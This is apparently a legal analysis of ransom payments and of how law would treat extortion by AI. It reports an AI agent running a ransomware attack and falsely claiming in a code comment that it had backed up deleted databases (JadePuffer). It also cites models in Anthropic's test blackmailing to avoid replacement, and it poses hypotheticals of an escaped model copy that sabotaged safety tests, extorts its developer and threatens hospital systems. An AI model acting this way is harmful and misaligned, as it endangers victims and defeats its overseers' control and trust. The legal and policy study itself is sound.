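Both sides still disagreed about the payment when Sullivan asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. His lawyers, Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello (2026), emphasised in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the chief executive had approved the payment and that 31 other employees knew about the incident. They also quoted the trial judge's remark that the payment was "part of the ability to solve the problem". No user data had leaked. The government's lawyers, Sauer, Duva and Laing (2026), replied in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* that Sullivan had used the programme to "launder the ransom payment". They added that the same judge had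 warned that the next defendant in a similar case would go to prison. The court declined to hear the case on 29 June (U.S. Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026).

These accounts are compatible. The payment may have protected Uber's customers, as the trial judge thought, but hiding it could still be a crime. The hackers later broke into another company, Lynda.com, and tried to ransom its data too. If Uber had reported them in November 2016, that attack might not have happened.

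### The $400 million for Iran

No court has ruled on the other disputed case, in which the payer was the US government. In the 1970s Iran paid money into an American trust fund to buy weapons. After the 1979 revolution the US stopped delivering them and kept the balance, about $400 million. Iran claimed it back at a tribunal in The Hague that the two countries set up in 1981 to resolve such disputes.

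On 17 January 2016, President Obama announced a settlement under which the US would return the $400 million and pay about $1.3 billion in interest. That weekend, the international agreement on Iran's nuclear programme took effect, and Iran freed several American prisoners, including the *Washington Post* journalist Jason Rezaian. The US in turn granted clemency to seven people, most of them accused or convicted of breaching sanctions on Iran. In August, the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that the US had delivered the $400 million that same weekend, in foreign banknotes on a cargo plane.

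The administration denied paying a ransom. Officials said that the money had always been Iran's, that the tribunal might have ordered the US to pay far more, and that separate teams had negotiated the settlement and the prisoners' release. They had used cash because sanctions had cut banking links between the two countries. Later in August, the State Department's spokesman acknowledged that the US had held the money back until the prisoners were on their way out of Iran. He described this as sensible use of leverage against a government the US didn't trust.

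Critics, including leading Republicans in Congress, replied that cash delivered in exchange for prisoners is a ransom, whatever else it may be. An Iranian militia commander had said the money was the price of the prisoners' freedom, and American officials had reportedly worried beforehand that the payment would look like a ransom. One of the freed prisoners, the pastor Saeed Abedini, said guards had told him their plane was waiting for another to arrive. Officials attributed the delay to difficulties over Rezaian's wife and mother. The debt was also less straightforward than the administration implied. In 2000 Congress had paid a similar sum to American victims of terrorism linked to Iran, and had barred the fund's return until the resulting claims against Iran were resolved to the US's satisfaction.

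Demanding payment of a debt can still be extortion. In *Harvey*, the kidnappers also thought that their victim owed them money. If Iran was holding the prisoners until the US paid, it was extorting payment of a debt. The spokesman's admission shows only that the US would not pay until Iran released the prisoners. Whether the payment was a ransom depends mainly on whether Iran would have released them without the money, which the public evidence doesn't establish.

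The payment was probably a real settlement that also helped free the prisoners. If the US would soon have had to pay at least as much, Iran gained little from holding the prisoners beyond earlier payment in a convenient form. If the claim was weak, or if the tribunal would have taken another ten years to decide it, Iran gained much more.

### Four questions that recur

These cases turn on the same four questions, though no statute or judgment lists them together.

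| | Did the payee have a prior claim? | Was the threatened act wrongful? | Did the payee create the danger? | Was the payment disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier settles a £50,000 invoice | Yes | No | No | Need not be |
| Times Travel gives up its commission | The airline honestly believed it owed nothing | No | Partly, by cutting the ticket allocation | Known to both parties |
| Uber pays the hackers | No | Yes | Yes | Hidden from the FTC for about a year |
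| US pays Iran | Yes, though its value is disputed | Yes, if Iran was holding the prisoners for payment | Yes | The settlement at once, the cash months later |

A lawful settlement resolves a claim that existed before the threat and does not depend on it. Hackers who break into a network sometimes send the company an invoice for "security consulting", but the company owed them nothing before the break-in. The claim can be weak, because the law encourages people to settle doubtful claims rather than take them all to trial.

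Whether the threatened act is wrongful usually matters more than whether the person demanding money has a claim, and wrongfulness can depend on technical rules. English law gives a mechanic who has repaired a car a right, called a lien, to keep it until the owner pays the bill. He isn't holding the car wrongfully, so the payment is not a ransom. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), a company that managed a publisher's subscriber database claimed the same right over the data until the publisher paid its fees. Like the mechanic, the company had an ordinary business claim, but the Court of Appeal held that it had no lien, because a lien requires possession of a physical thing and a database isn't one.

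Asking who created the danger is most useful when the payee threatens only to do nothing. In *The Port Caledonia and The Anna* (1903), two ships were drifting towards each other in a storm, and the master of a tug demanded "£1,000 or no rope". He hadn't caused the storm, and maritime law rewards people who save ships. The court set aside the agreement as extortionate but still awarded him £200. If he had cut the ships' anchor cables, he would have deserved nothing. A hacker who uses a security flaw to steal data and then charges for information about the flaw is in a similar position to a tug master who cut the cables.

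Disclosure is mainly evidence of what the parties thought they were doing, and it doesn't decide whether a payment is a ransom. A family that publicly announces it has paid a kidnapper has still paid a ransom, and many honest settlements are confidential. A false description does count against a payer, such as the one in Uber's agreement or the "security" costs in Chiquita's accounts. Hiding a payment from an authority that is entitled to know about it can also be a crime in itself. If Sullivan had paid the same hackers the same $100,000 and told the FTC, prosecutors would have had little basis for either charge on which the jury convicted him.

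## How would these laws treat a payment demanded by an AI?

When an AI demands money, the law restricts the payer much as it would if a human had made the demand, but there may be nobody to punish for demanding it. In the UK and the US, a developer could usually pay its own escaped model without committing an offence, as long as nobody on a sanctions list received the money and the developer had no reason to suspect that the money might fund terrorism. The hardest case is an AI that makes a political demand, because UK terrorism law depends partly on the purpose behind a threat, and no court has decided whether an AI can have a purpose.

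### Who would receive the money?

An AI can store the secret key to a bitcoin wallet, which lets it spend what is in the wallet. But it can't own the money a payer sends, because only people and organisations can own property. The legal recipient depends on how the AI asks for payment.

If a gang runs the AI and holds the key to the wallet, paying the AI means paying the gang. If the AI alone holds the key, it is unclear who owns the money. The payer could argue that it still owns the coins because it sent them under a threat and nobody else has acquired them. This argument would help little while the AI kept the key, but it could help if the coins later reached an exchange, as they did in *AA v Persons Unknown*.

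The AI might instead ask the payer to give the money to a trustee. English law makes this difficult because a trust needs a beneficiary who can take the trustee to court, unless it is charitable or falls under one of a few old exceptions, such as trusts to look after a pet. An AI can't sue, so a trustee who accepted £2 million "for the model" would probably hold it for whoever had paid it. But many American states allow a trust for a purpose with no beneficiary for a limited period, often 21 years.

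A charity owns a donation outright and must spend it on its charitable purposes. The AI can choose the charity but has no legal control over the money afterwards, so a donation is useful to the AI only if the AI cares about the cause.

Finally, the AI could ask the payer to rent servers for it from a computing company. The payer might then be unable to get its money back even if it could prove duress. Under the American *Restatement*, a victim can't undo a contract with someone who gave value in good faith and had no reason to know about the threat. English law is similar. A charity that received the payment would have a weaker claim to keep the money than the computing company, because it gave nothing in return.

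### JadePuffer

The closest real case is an attack that Sysdig, a cloud security firm, calls JadePuffer. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*, reported Sysdig's claim that an AI agent planned and carried out the whole attack without human direction. CyberScoop dates the attack to late June 2026 and says the agent did not perform every step.

In *JADEPUFFER*, which Sysdig published on 1 July, Clark (2026) reports that the agent broke into a server through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It searched the server for passwords, cloud accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. It then moved to its real target, a separate server that held a company's production database, and logged in with an administrator's password. Sysdig could not establish where the password came from.

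The agent tried to create an administrator account for itself, and the login failed. It worked out the fault and sent a correction 31 seconds later. It then encrypted 1,342 records that held the settings for the company's services, deleted the originals, and left a ransom note in the database with a bitcoin address and an email address. It also deleted entire databases. In a code comment, the agent claimed that it had backed them up to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup.

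A victim who paid could not have recovered the encrypted records, because the agent had generated a random encryption key, displayed it once on its own screen, and never stored it or sent it to anyone. A human extortionist might also lose a key or lie about having one, but here the agent demanded a ransom for records it had already made unrecoverable.

The payment might not have reached the attacker either. The bitcoin address in the note is a standard example in developer documentation and appears many times in the text that AI models learn from. It is also a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin in 737 transactions and now holds nothing. Clark suggests that the model may have reproduced the address from its training data, in which case the wallet belongs to a stranger who collects whatever people send there. Clark's other explanation is that the operator may have given the agent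 a real address that happens to match the example. Sysdig couldn't see the agent's instructions, so it couldn't tell which explanation was true.

According to ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*, Clark later clarified that a person had set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and chosen the victim, and that the AI managed the rest. Financial Express' *All about JadePuffer and why world’s first AI-ransomware attack needed a human* quotes him saying that a human "set up and pointed the operation". The article also says the database credentials came from an earlier, unrelated break-in, although Sysdig's original report had said their origin was unknown.

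Even the narrower claim that the AI ran the attack once a human had launched it calls for caution. The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* notes that neither the victim, the police nor any other security firm had confirmed the account, and that Sysdig sells products for detecting such attacks. Sysdig relied partly on the speed of the corrections as evidence, but Mascellino (2026), in *Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE*, describes a human who broke into a system and reached a second server in eight seconds. The explanatory comments throughout the JadePuffer code are stronger evidence that a language model wrote it than that nobody was watching.

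If JadePuffer's victim had paid, the legal position would have depended on who owned the wallet. If the operator owned it, the victim would have faced the familiar problem of paying a criminal, who in this case used an AI as a tool. If a stranger owned it, the victim would have paid someone who had demanded nothing. That payment could still have breached sanctions if the stranger was on a sanctions list, and the victim might have had a claim to recover the money as a mistaken payment. The victim also had no record of kept promises to rely on, unlike the shipowners who paid Somali pirates.

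The operator's next attack was more competent. Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that Sysdig attributed the new malware to the same operator because it carried the same contact email address. This time the malware locked its encryption key with a second key that only the operator was likely to hold, so a victim who paid might have recovered the files. Victims of the two attacks would not have been able to tell from the ransom notes whether paying could recover their files.

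### Which crimes need a human offender?

Under the Theft Act, only a "person" can commit blackmail, which in English statutes includes companies but not software. In the US, the Hobbs Act has the same limit. If a model threatens to publish someone's secrets unless they pay, and no human intended it to, nobody has committed blackmail, even though the demand looks exactly like blackmail to the victim.

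An English court would very probably treat a person who told an AI agent to extort money as the offender, because English law holds people responsible for crimes they commit through an "innocent agent". For example, an adult who sends a nine-year-old into a shop to steal is guilty of the theft, because a child under ten can't commit a crime. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) makes the same point less formally about JadePuffer, saying that accountability traces back to the human behind the agent.

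An operator who gave vague instructions is harder to convict. Suppose someone gives an agent access to a stolen account and tells it to make as much money as it can, and the agent decides to threaten the account's owner. The operator may have been reckless about what the agent would do, but recklessness is not enough for blackmail. A British prosecutor would probably turn to the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which punishes unauthorised acts that damage or disrupt a computer even when the offender was only reckless about the damage.

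None of this makes paying riskier, because the legality of paying an ordinary ransom does not depend on whether the recipient has committed a crime. The lack of an offender matters more afterwards, when the victim wants the police to arrest somebody or a court to order compensation.

A payer who broke some other law might also need to plead duress, which usually involves a threat from another person. This probably would not be a serious obstacle, because English courts recognise a related defence called duress of circumstances. It applies to people who break the law to escape a danger of death or serious injury when nobody has demanded that they commit a crime. If it can cover someone escaping a flood, it should also cover someone paying an AI that is about to cut off a patient's treatment.

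### Can a government put an AI on a sanctions list?

The US Treasury has already tried to use sanctions against software. Tornado Cash is a set of programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain and make cryptocurrency harder to trace. A user who deposits 100 ether, Ethereum's currency, in a shared pool gets a secret key for later withdrawing 100 ether to a different wallet. If enough people use the pool, an observer can't match the withdrawals to the deposits. North Korea's Lazarus Group used Tornado Cash to launder stolen money. In August 2022 OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, added Tornado Cash to its sanctions list.

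Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury. Some had used the software for ordinary reasons, including one who wanted to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, decided their appeal in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024). The sanctions statutes let the government block "property" in which a foreign person or entity has an "interest". The Treasury argued that the people who ran Tornado Cash formed an entity, that the smart contracts were property, and that the entity had an interest in them. The trial judge had agreed on all three points.

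The Fifth Circuit reversed the decision on the second point alone. It held that property means something a person can own, and that owning it includes some power to keep others from using it. In 2020, the developers permanently gave up control of at least 20 of the smart contracts. After that, nobody could change them, delete them or stop anyone from using them. Even after the listing, the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money.

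The Treasury's regulations define property to include contracts and services "of any nature". Willett replied that a contract needs at least two parties, and that these smart contracts had no second party. The trial judge had compared them to a vending machine, which also makes a standing offer to anyone who puts money in, but a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. The smart contracts were not services either, because a service involves human effort and these were at most tools for providing one.

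The court took no position on whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" or had an "interest" in the software. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025. Levin, McDonald and colleagues, in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, call the ruling significant, but it may not reach far. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash* points out that many organisations keep some control over the networks they run, and the court's reasoning would not seem to apply to them.

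Most escaped AI models would be closer to the vending machine than to Tornado Cash, because the developer owns rights in the model and whoever owns the servers can switch them off. A model that had copied itself to thousands of unknown machines would be harder to control, but somebody would still own each machine. So *Van Loon* would probably not stop the US from blocking a model that belonged to a foreign company on the sanctions list.

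Blocking an AI as somebody's property is different from listing the AI itself as a sanctioned person. OFAC did not claim that the Tornado Cash software was a person. Its regulations define a person as an individual or an entity, and its examples of entities are all organisations, such as companies, trusts and groups. The UK's Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 similarly covers individuals, companies, organisations and combinations of people. An AI with no human behind it doesn't fit either definition, so a government that wanted to stop payments to it would have to list those who helped it, such as a company that knowingly gave it servers.

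A payer can't rely much on this, because the message demanding payment rarely proves that no human is involved. Paying a listed gang is unlawful even if the gang has an AI write its ransom notes.

### Can an AI act for a political cause?

The UK's terrorist funding offences depend on what the money might be used for. If an AI can commit acts of terrorism, paying it could be a crime even if no human is behind the demand. The difficulty is that the definition of terrorism requires the action or threat to be made "for the purpose of" advancing a political, religious, racial or ideological cause.

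Jonathan Hall KC, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, has considered a related problem. In January 2024 he wrote in the *Telegraph* about talking to chatbots on Character.AI, one of which presented itself as a senior figure in Islamic State and tried to recruit him. He said that only humans can commit terrorism offences, and that it was hard to identify anyone legally responsible for what such a chatbot said. In his annual report published in July 2025, he suggested that the government consider an offence that would punish people who create or possess a computer program designed to stir up hatred.

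Hall's opinion is influential but not binding, and it does not settle the ransom question. He was asking who could be prosecuted for a chatbot's words, whereas in a ransom case the possible defendant is the person or company that pays. The payer could in principle be guilty of funding terrorism even if the AI could never be guilty of committing it.

The wording of the Terrorism Act supports arguments both for and against applying it to an AI's actions. Section 1 defines terrorism as "the use or threat of action" and doesn't say that a person must take the action. An AI that disables hospital systems to force a change in the law puts patients in the same danger as a human who does so. If the AI's behaviour consistently serves that aim, it is natural to call that its purpose, at least in everyday language.

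On the other hand, one part of the definition covers action that endangers any life except that of "the person committing the action", so the drafters evidently had a human in mind. A "cause" also seems to be something that people believe in, and it is not clear that an AI believes in anything. Courts are reluctant to stretch a criminal statute to cover something Parliament did not foresee, particularly when the defendant would be the victim of the threat. On balance, a court would probably hold that an AI acting entirely alone doesn't have the required purpose, though a judge could easily decide otherwise after an attack that killed people.

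The payer's greater risk is that a human is behind the demand. An extremist could use an AI to deliver a threat, and the purpose would then be the extremist's. Under section 15(3), the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that such a person existed, because it is enough that the payer had reasonable cause to suspect that the money might go to terrorism. A developer that received a political demand from what seemed to be its own model would have to consider whether someone had stolen the model and was directing it.

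American law is more lenient toward the payer here. The main offence covers support for a designated foreign organisation, and an AI is not one. The other offences require the payer to know or intend that the money will be used for specified crimes. A developer that only feared a terrorist might be behind the AI would probably not commit any of these offences by paying.

### The running case

In variant 1, a copy of the developer's model offers to reveal which safety tests it sabotaged if the developer gives £2 million to a charity. The developer can lawfully pay as long as the charity has no connection to a listed person or a terrorist group. The donation resembles a reward, although the copy caused the damage it is offering to explain. It isn't a ransom, because the copy hasn't threatened anyone, or a settlement, because the copy had no claim to the money.

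The developer's directors would have to believe in good faith that the payment benefited the company, and they could reasonably see a benefit in learning which of its safety tests had failed. They would run a greater risk by concealing what the payment was for. If they recorded it as ordinary charitable giving while a regulator was asking about those tests, they could face an obstruction charge like the one against Uber's Joseph Sullivan.

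In variant 2, the copy will publish stolen customer records unless it receives £2 million in cryptocurrency. This is plainly a ransom, and paying it is lawful if nobody on a sanctions list receives any of the money. Although the law is fairly clear, the developer may not know who is behind the demand. The copy could be acting alone, working for a gang, or relaying demands from someone who has hijacked it. Unlike most victims, the developer may be able to work out from its own records how the copy escaped and whether a human helped. It would then have less excuse for overlooking signs of a listed gang.

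In variant 3, the copy will disable hospital booking systems unless it receives payment and the government withdraws a law on AI. It is uncertain whether the developer can lawfully pay in the UK. The payment is probably not terrorist financing if the copy is acting alone, for the reasons given above, but it probably is if the developer has grounds to suspect that a political extremist is involved. The developer can pay but cannot withdraw the law, so the copy would still have a reason to attack after being paid, and it could use the money to do so.

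The sensible course would be to ask the National Crime Agency for consent before paying. If there was no time, the developer could argue that it paid to save patients' lives. That argument would be weaker if the hospitals could switch to paper bookings for a few days, as many have during earlier ransomware attacks. In the US, paying would probably be lawful unless the developer knew a terrorist group was involved, or unless the money reached someone on the sanctions list.

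### Changing one fact at a time

If the wallet belongs to a gang on a sanctions list, paying in variants 2 and 3 becomes unlawful in both countries, even though an AI made the demand. Variant 1 has no wallet, but paying would also be unlawful if the gang controlled the charity.

If an NHS hospital pays instead of the developer, the payment in variant 2 or 3 probably breaches government policy today, though that alone does not make it a crime. Once the planned ban on ransomware payments by public bodies is in force, such a payment would probably also be unlawful, unless the copy used stolen passwords instead of malicious software and the ban did not cover that. A hospital that bought information about sabotage, as in variant 1, would not be paying a ransom.

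Finally, suppose we change variant 1 so that the copy is still sabotaging safety tests and makes clear that it won't stop until the charity receives the £2 million. The developer is now paying to end a harm, so the donation is a ransom. If a human had told the copy to make this demand, that person would probably be guilty of blackmail. But the developer could still lawfully pay, because there is no general ban on paying ransoms.

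The developer would have a better chance of recovering the money. It paid the charity £2 million because of a threat and the charity gave nothing in return, so a court might order the charity to repay it even though the charity had done nothing wrong. Courts have set aside gifts obtained by a third party's improper pressure, but that third party has always been human.

| Case | Could the payer lawfully pay? | Deciding rule | Confidence |
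|---|---|---|---|
| Variant 1: information for a donation | Yes | No ban on paying for information | High |
| Variant 1, with sabotage continuing until payment | Yes, although it is a ransom | No general ban on ransoms | High |
| Variant 2: stolen records | Yes, if no listed person benefits | Sanctions | High on the law, low on who is behind the wallet |
| Variant 2 or 3, with a listed gang's wallet | No | Sanctions | Very high |
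| Variant 2, with an NHS hospital paying | Yes at present, but probably not under the planned ban | Ban on payments by public bodies | High on current law, moderate on the ban |
| Variant 3: hospital systems and a political demand | Uncertain in the UK, probably yes in the US | Terrorist financing | Low in the UK, moderate in the US |
| Variant 3, with an NHS hospital paying | Uncertain at present, and probably not under the planned ban | Terrorist financing, then the ban | Low on current law, moderate on the ban |

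### Whom would the developer have to tell?

The most relevant law in force is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including the largest AI companies. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined up to $1 million for failing to report.

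The Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), alters them or copies them out without authorisation, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

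Three of the four categories require someone to have been harmed. A model that escapes and threatens people may therefore not trigger a report until it carries out the threat, unless it also deceived its developer in the way the last category describes. Variant 1 probably fits that category, since the copy secretly sabotaged safety tests. Variants 2 and 3 fit only if the copy escaped by deceiving the developer and the escape showed a serious enough risk. If variant 3 fits, the 24-hour deadline would probably apply because of the danger to patients.

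SB 53 also contains one of the few statutory references to extortion by an AI. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be extortion "if the conduct had been committed by a human". The drafters avoided the question of whether an AI can commit the crime. However, the definition covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident, so a £2 million ransom for customer records would fall far below the threshold.

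European rules are stricter about escapes. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which several leading developers have signed, gives them five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying out its own weights, and two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer that had signed the code would probably have to report the escape in all three variants, even if the copy never asked for money. New York's RAISE Act will add another reporting duty from 1 January 2027, with a deadline of 72 hours.

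The developer would also have duties that have nothing to do with AI:

| Authority | Why the developer would tell it | When | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner (UK) | The copy has stolen personal data | Within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach | 2 |
| Affected customers (UK) | The theft puts them at high risk | Without undue delay | 2 |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (US) | A company listed in the US has had a material cybersecurity incident | Within four business days of deciding that it is material | Probably 2, possibly 1 and 3 |
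| National Crime Agency (UK) | The developer wants consent because it suspects a link to terrorism | Before paying, if possible | 3 |

Sanctions law gives the developer a strong incentive to report but usually doesn't require it. In variant 2, a prompt report to the police and to OFAC or its British counterpart, OFSI, would reduce the likely penalty if the wallet turned out to belong to a sanctioned gang. The UK's planned duty to report ransomware attacks within 72 hours would probably also cover variant 2 if the developer was large enough.

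The UK has no equivalent of SB 53, and English law imposes no general duty to report a crime. A British developer not covered by the American or European rules could therefore make the donation in variant 1, learn that its safety tests had been worthless, and lawfully tell no one.

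## Do bans on ransom payments deter extortion, and would they deter an AI?

A ban on ransom payments deters extortion only if it makes threats not worth making, and most bans leave too many victims free to pay. Research on kidnapping suggests that paying encourages kidnappers, but the evidence that refusing to pay protects anyone is weaker. An AI might understand a ban better than most kidnappers do, but it might also want something other than money or have little to lose by making a threat.

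### The deterrence argument

Supporters of a ban reason that if victims can't pay, extortionists will earn nothing and give up. This depends on four assumptions about the extortionist:

- It makes threats because it expects payment.
- It knows about the ban.
- It believes that victims will obey the ban, even when refusing is very costly.
- It has something better to do than make threats that rarely pay.

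A gang that runs ransomware as a business may fit this description well. A terrorist group that kidnaps people for publicity does not, because it gets publicity whether or not anyone pays. The ban must also reduce actual payments, since a company that pays in secret gives the gang the same income as before.

### Why a partial ban may fail

Suppose an attack costs a gang £50,000, and a victim who pays hands over £1 million.

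| Chance that the victim pays | Average income per attack | Average profit per attack |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | £400,000 | £350,000 |
| 25% | £250,000 | £200,000 |
| 10% | £100,000 | £50,000 |
| 5% | £50,000 | Nothing |
| 2% | £20,000 | A loss of £30,000 |

Even a ban that succeeded by most standards, cutting the chance of payment from 40% to 25%, would leave the gang with an average profit of £200,000 per attack. The gang would lose money only if the chance fell below 5%. It could also make up for the ban by demanding more. A £1.6 million ransom with a 25% chance of payment brings in as much on average as a £1 million ransom did at 40%, though fewer victims would pay the higher amount.

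Getting the payment rate below 5% is hard with a ban that covers only some victims. Suppose a ban covers a fifth of victims and they all obey, while the rest still pay 40% of the time. A gang that attacks at random then receives a ransom in 32% of cases and makes an average profit of £270,000 per attack. If the gang can tell who is covered, it will attack the others and lose nothing from the ban.

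A partial ban may still protect the country that adopts it. A gang with time for only ten attacks a year will choose the most profitable targets, so if British victims yield an average profit of £200,000 under the ban and French ones yield £300,000, it should switch to French victims. This protects Britain only if gangs choose their victims by country, and it doesn't reduce the total number of attacks.

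### What happens when governments refuse to pay kidnappers

The main statistical evidence against paying comes from terrorist kidnappings. In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) used a statistical model to find dates when the rate of kidnapping changed in three groups of countries, which gave in to kidnappers to different degrees. Kidnappers' successes in negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period from 1978 to 2013. Horner (2016), in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, quotes Sandler as saying that a government that gives in is "essentially trading one for one", because kidnappers will take about one more hostage for each one it frees.

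Brian Michael Jenkins of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has studied hostage policy since the 1970s and has worked on cases in which private clients paid. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, gives the study's figures for how often kidnappers obtained a concession:

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
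| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the EU | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries thought to pay, such as France and Germany | 20.2% | 23.8% |

The gap is smaller than the governments' stated policies imply. Kidnappers obtained something in about a tenth of the American and British cases after 2001, and in less than a quarter of cases involving the countries thought to pay. The study therefore compares frequent concessions with less frequent ones, so it can't show what a complete ban would do. The last two groups also overlap, because France and Germany belong to both, so similar results for the two don't independently confirm each other.

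Other researchers have found no sign that refusing to pay protects a country's citizens. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, a study of 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001, found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. Jenkins also describes a 2015 West Point study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, which concluded that jihadist groups mostly seized whoever was available. Kidnappings of French citizens had not noticeably increased, despite France's reputation for paying.

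Counts of kidnapped citizens can't show whether refusing to pay deters kidnappers, because they also depend on how many of a country's citizens live and travel in dangerous places. Sandler accepts that Americans will be the most frequent victims whatever their government does, but he thinks kidnappers would have taken many more if it had paid. Nobody can observe how many more, so his conclusion depends on the statistical model being right.

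Both sides may be partly right. Loertscher and Milton allow for the possibility that ransoms help a group expand and take more hostages of every nationality, without making it more selective about whom it takes. One country's refusal to pay would then protect everyone slightly, and its own citizens hardly more than anyone else.

Those citizens do seem more likely to be killed if they are taken hostage. According to the West Point figures, jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of those from other Western countries. PBS reported that Americans made up less than a fifth of New America's cases but 41 of the 90 hostages killed by their captors. Jenkins points out that jihadists' hatred of the US may explain part of this. But jihadists were also hostile to France, and they released French hostages much more often.

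### Why kidnappers may ignore a refusal to pay

Jenkins suggests that kidnappers may not know about a no-concessions policy, may not believe it, or may not care. Using a database of terrorist incidents, he counts 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016. Remote tribal groups or lone individuals carried out 18 of these kidnappings, and probably did not know what American policy was.

Others had reason to doubt it. In the 1980s the US secretly sold weapons to Iran so that Iran would persuade its allies in Lebanon to release American hostages. As some hostages came home, kidnappers took more to trade.

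Kidnappers can also look for someone else to pay. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the early 1970s, guerrillas began kidnapping company executives, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Brazil's government gave in, and demands rose there too. It released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969, 40 for the German ambassador the following June, and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, whom guerrillas kidnapped that December.

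Kidnapping later declined in both countries, and in Uruguay, whose government had refused to make concessions. Jenkins thinks it declined mainly because the groups responsible were destroyed, often by brutal means. He thinks catching kidnappers matters more than any policy on ransoms. American families routinely pay ransoms for kidnappings within the US, sometimes with the FBI's help, but the crime is uncommon there because kidnappers are likely to go to prison.

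Even force deters only people who care whether they lose. Brandt and colleagues found that killing terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings, because religious fundamentalists were responsible for so many of them.

Jenkins writes that the laws Italy and Colombia passed against paying ransoms had "little apparent effect", but he gives no figures. The effects of both countries' laws are hard to evaluate. Colombia's Constitutional Court cut back its restrictions within a year, and Italy's asset freeze may have reduced only the number of kidnappings that families reported, not the number that occurred.

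### What happens when ransomware victims stop paying

Even without a national ban, ransomware victims have become less willing to pay. Help Net Security cites figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, showing that total payments fell for the second year running in 2025, to about $820 million. Fewer than 30% of victims paid, the lowest proportion on record. Britain's proposed ban is unlikely to have caused the decline, because payments began to fall in 2024, before the government proposed it, and it was not in force in 2025.

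If the costs in the earlier example are roughly right, a gang would still make £250,000 from an average attack when 30% of victims pay. A low payment rate is good for victims, but it would have to fall much further before gangs gave up.

MacColl and Mott, in *Assessing UK Ransomware Policy*, describe a workshop that RUSI held in February 2025 on the British proposals. Most of the 38 participants were senior people from industry, including insurers, lawyers and firms that help victims recover. According to Help Net Security, some of them doubted that a ban would prevent many attacks, because most attackers strike wherever they find an opportunity and don't target Britain in particular. They expected a ban to reduce payments, but Britain probably accounts for less than a tenth of ransomware victims worldwide, so the gangs would hardly notice the loss.

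In RUSI's *Businesses banned from paying hackers' ransoms to target cybercrime* (2025), MacColl says it would probably take "a full payment ban" to get criminals' attention. These are opinions, and some of the participants earn money from ransomware cases, but their reasoning fits the arithmetic above.

North Carolina and Florida already ban public bodies from paying ransoms, so researchers could look for better evidence by comparing attacks on public bodies there with attacks on those in neighbouring states. Finding no difference would be hard to interpret, however, because a gang that scans the internet for weak systems may break into a school district without knowing which state it is in.

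### Would an AI respond to a ban?

A ban on payments has no effect on an extortionist that demands something other than money. In Anthropic's blackmail test, the models were trying to avoid replacement, and the fictional company could have given in without paying anyone. A ban also wouldn't affect a model that was only continuing a familiar kind of story, as Anthropic's researchers thought Claude was. Changing how developers train such a model would probably do more to prevent extortion than changing the law.

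A more calculating AI might still have much lower costs than a human gang. If each attack cost £500 instead of £50,000, a £1 million ransom would cover the cost even if only one victim in 2,000 paid. No ban is likely to achieve that level of obedience. (A human gang that used AI to carry out its attacks would have the same advantage.)

An AI is more likely than a kidnapper in the desert to know about a ban, because it may have read the statute during training. But it may also have read about the exceptions, the rarity of prosecutions and the American arms sales to Iran. It might not know about a ban that Parliament passed after its training ended.

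The AI must also believe that people will keep refusing. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Tobias Baumann, who studies how future conflicts could cause large-scale suffering, mentions an argument that people have the advantage when an AI can predict their behaviour but they can't predict the AI's. If a government is truly determined not to pay, the AI can see that and has no reason to make a threat. But the AI might commit itself first to carrying out the threat, and leave the government to decide whether to give in. Baumann finds no obvious winner even when each side can predict the other perfectly.

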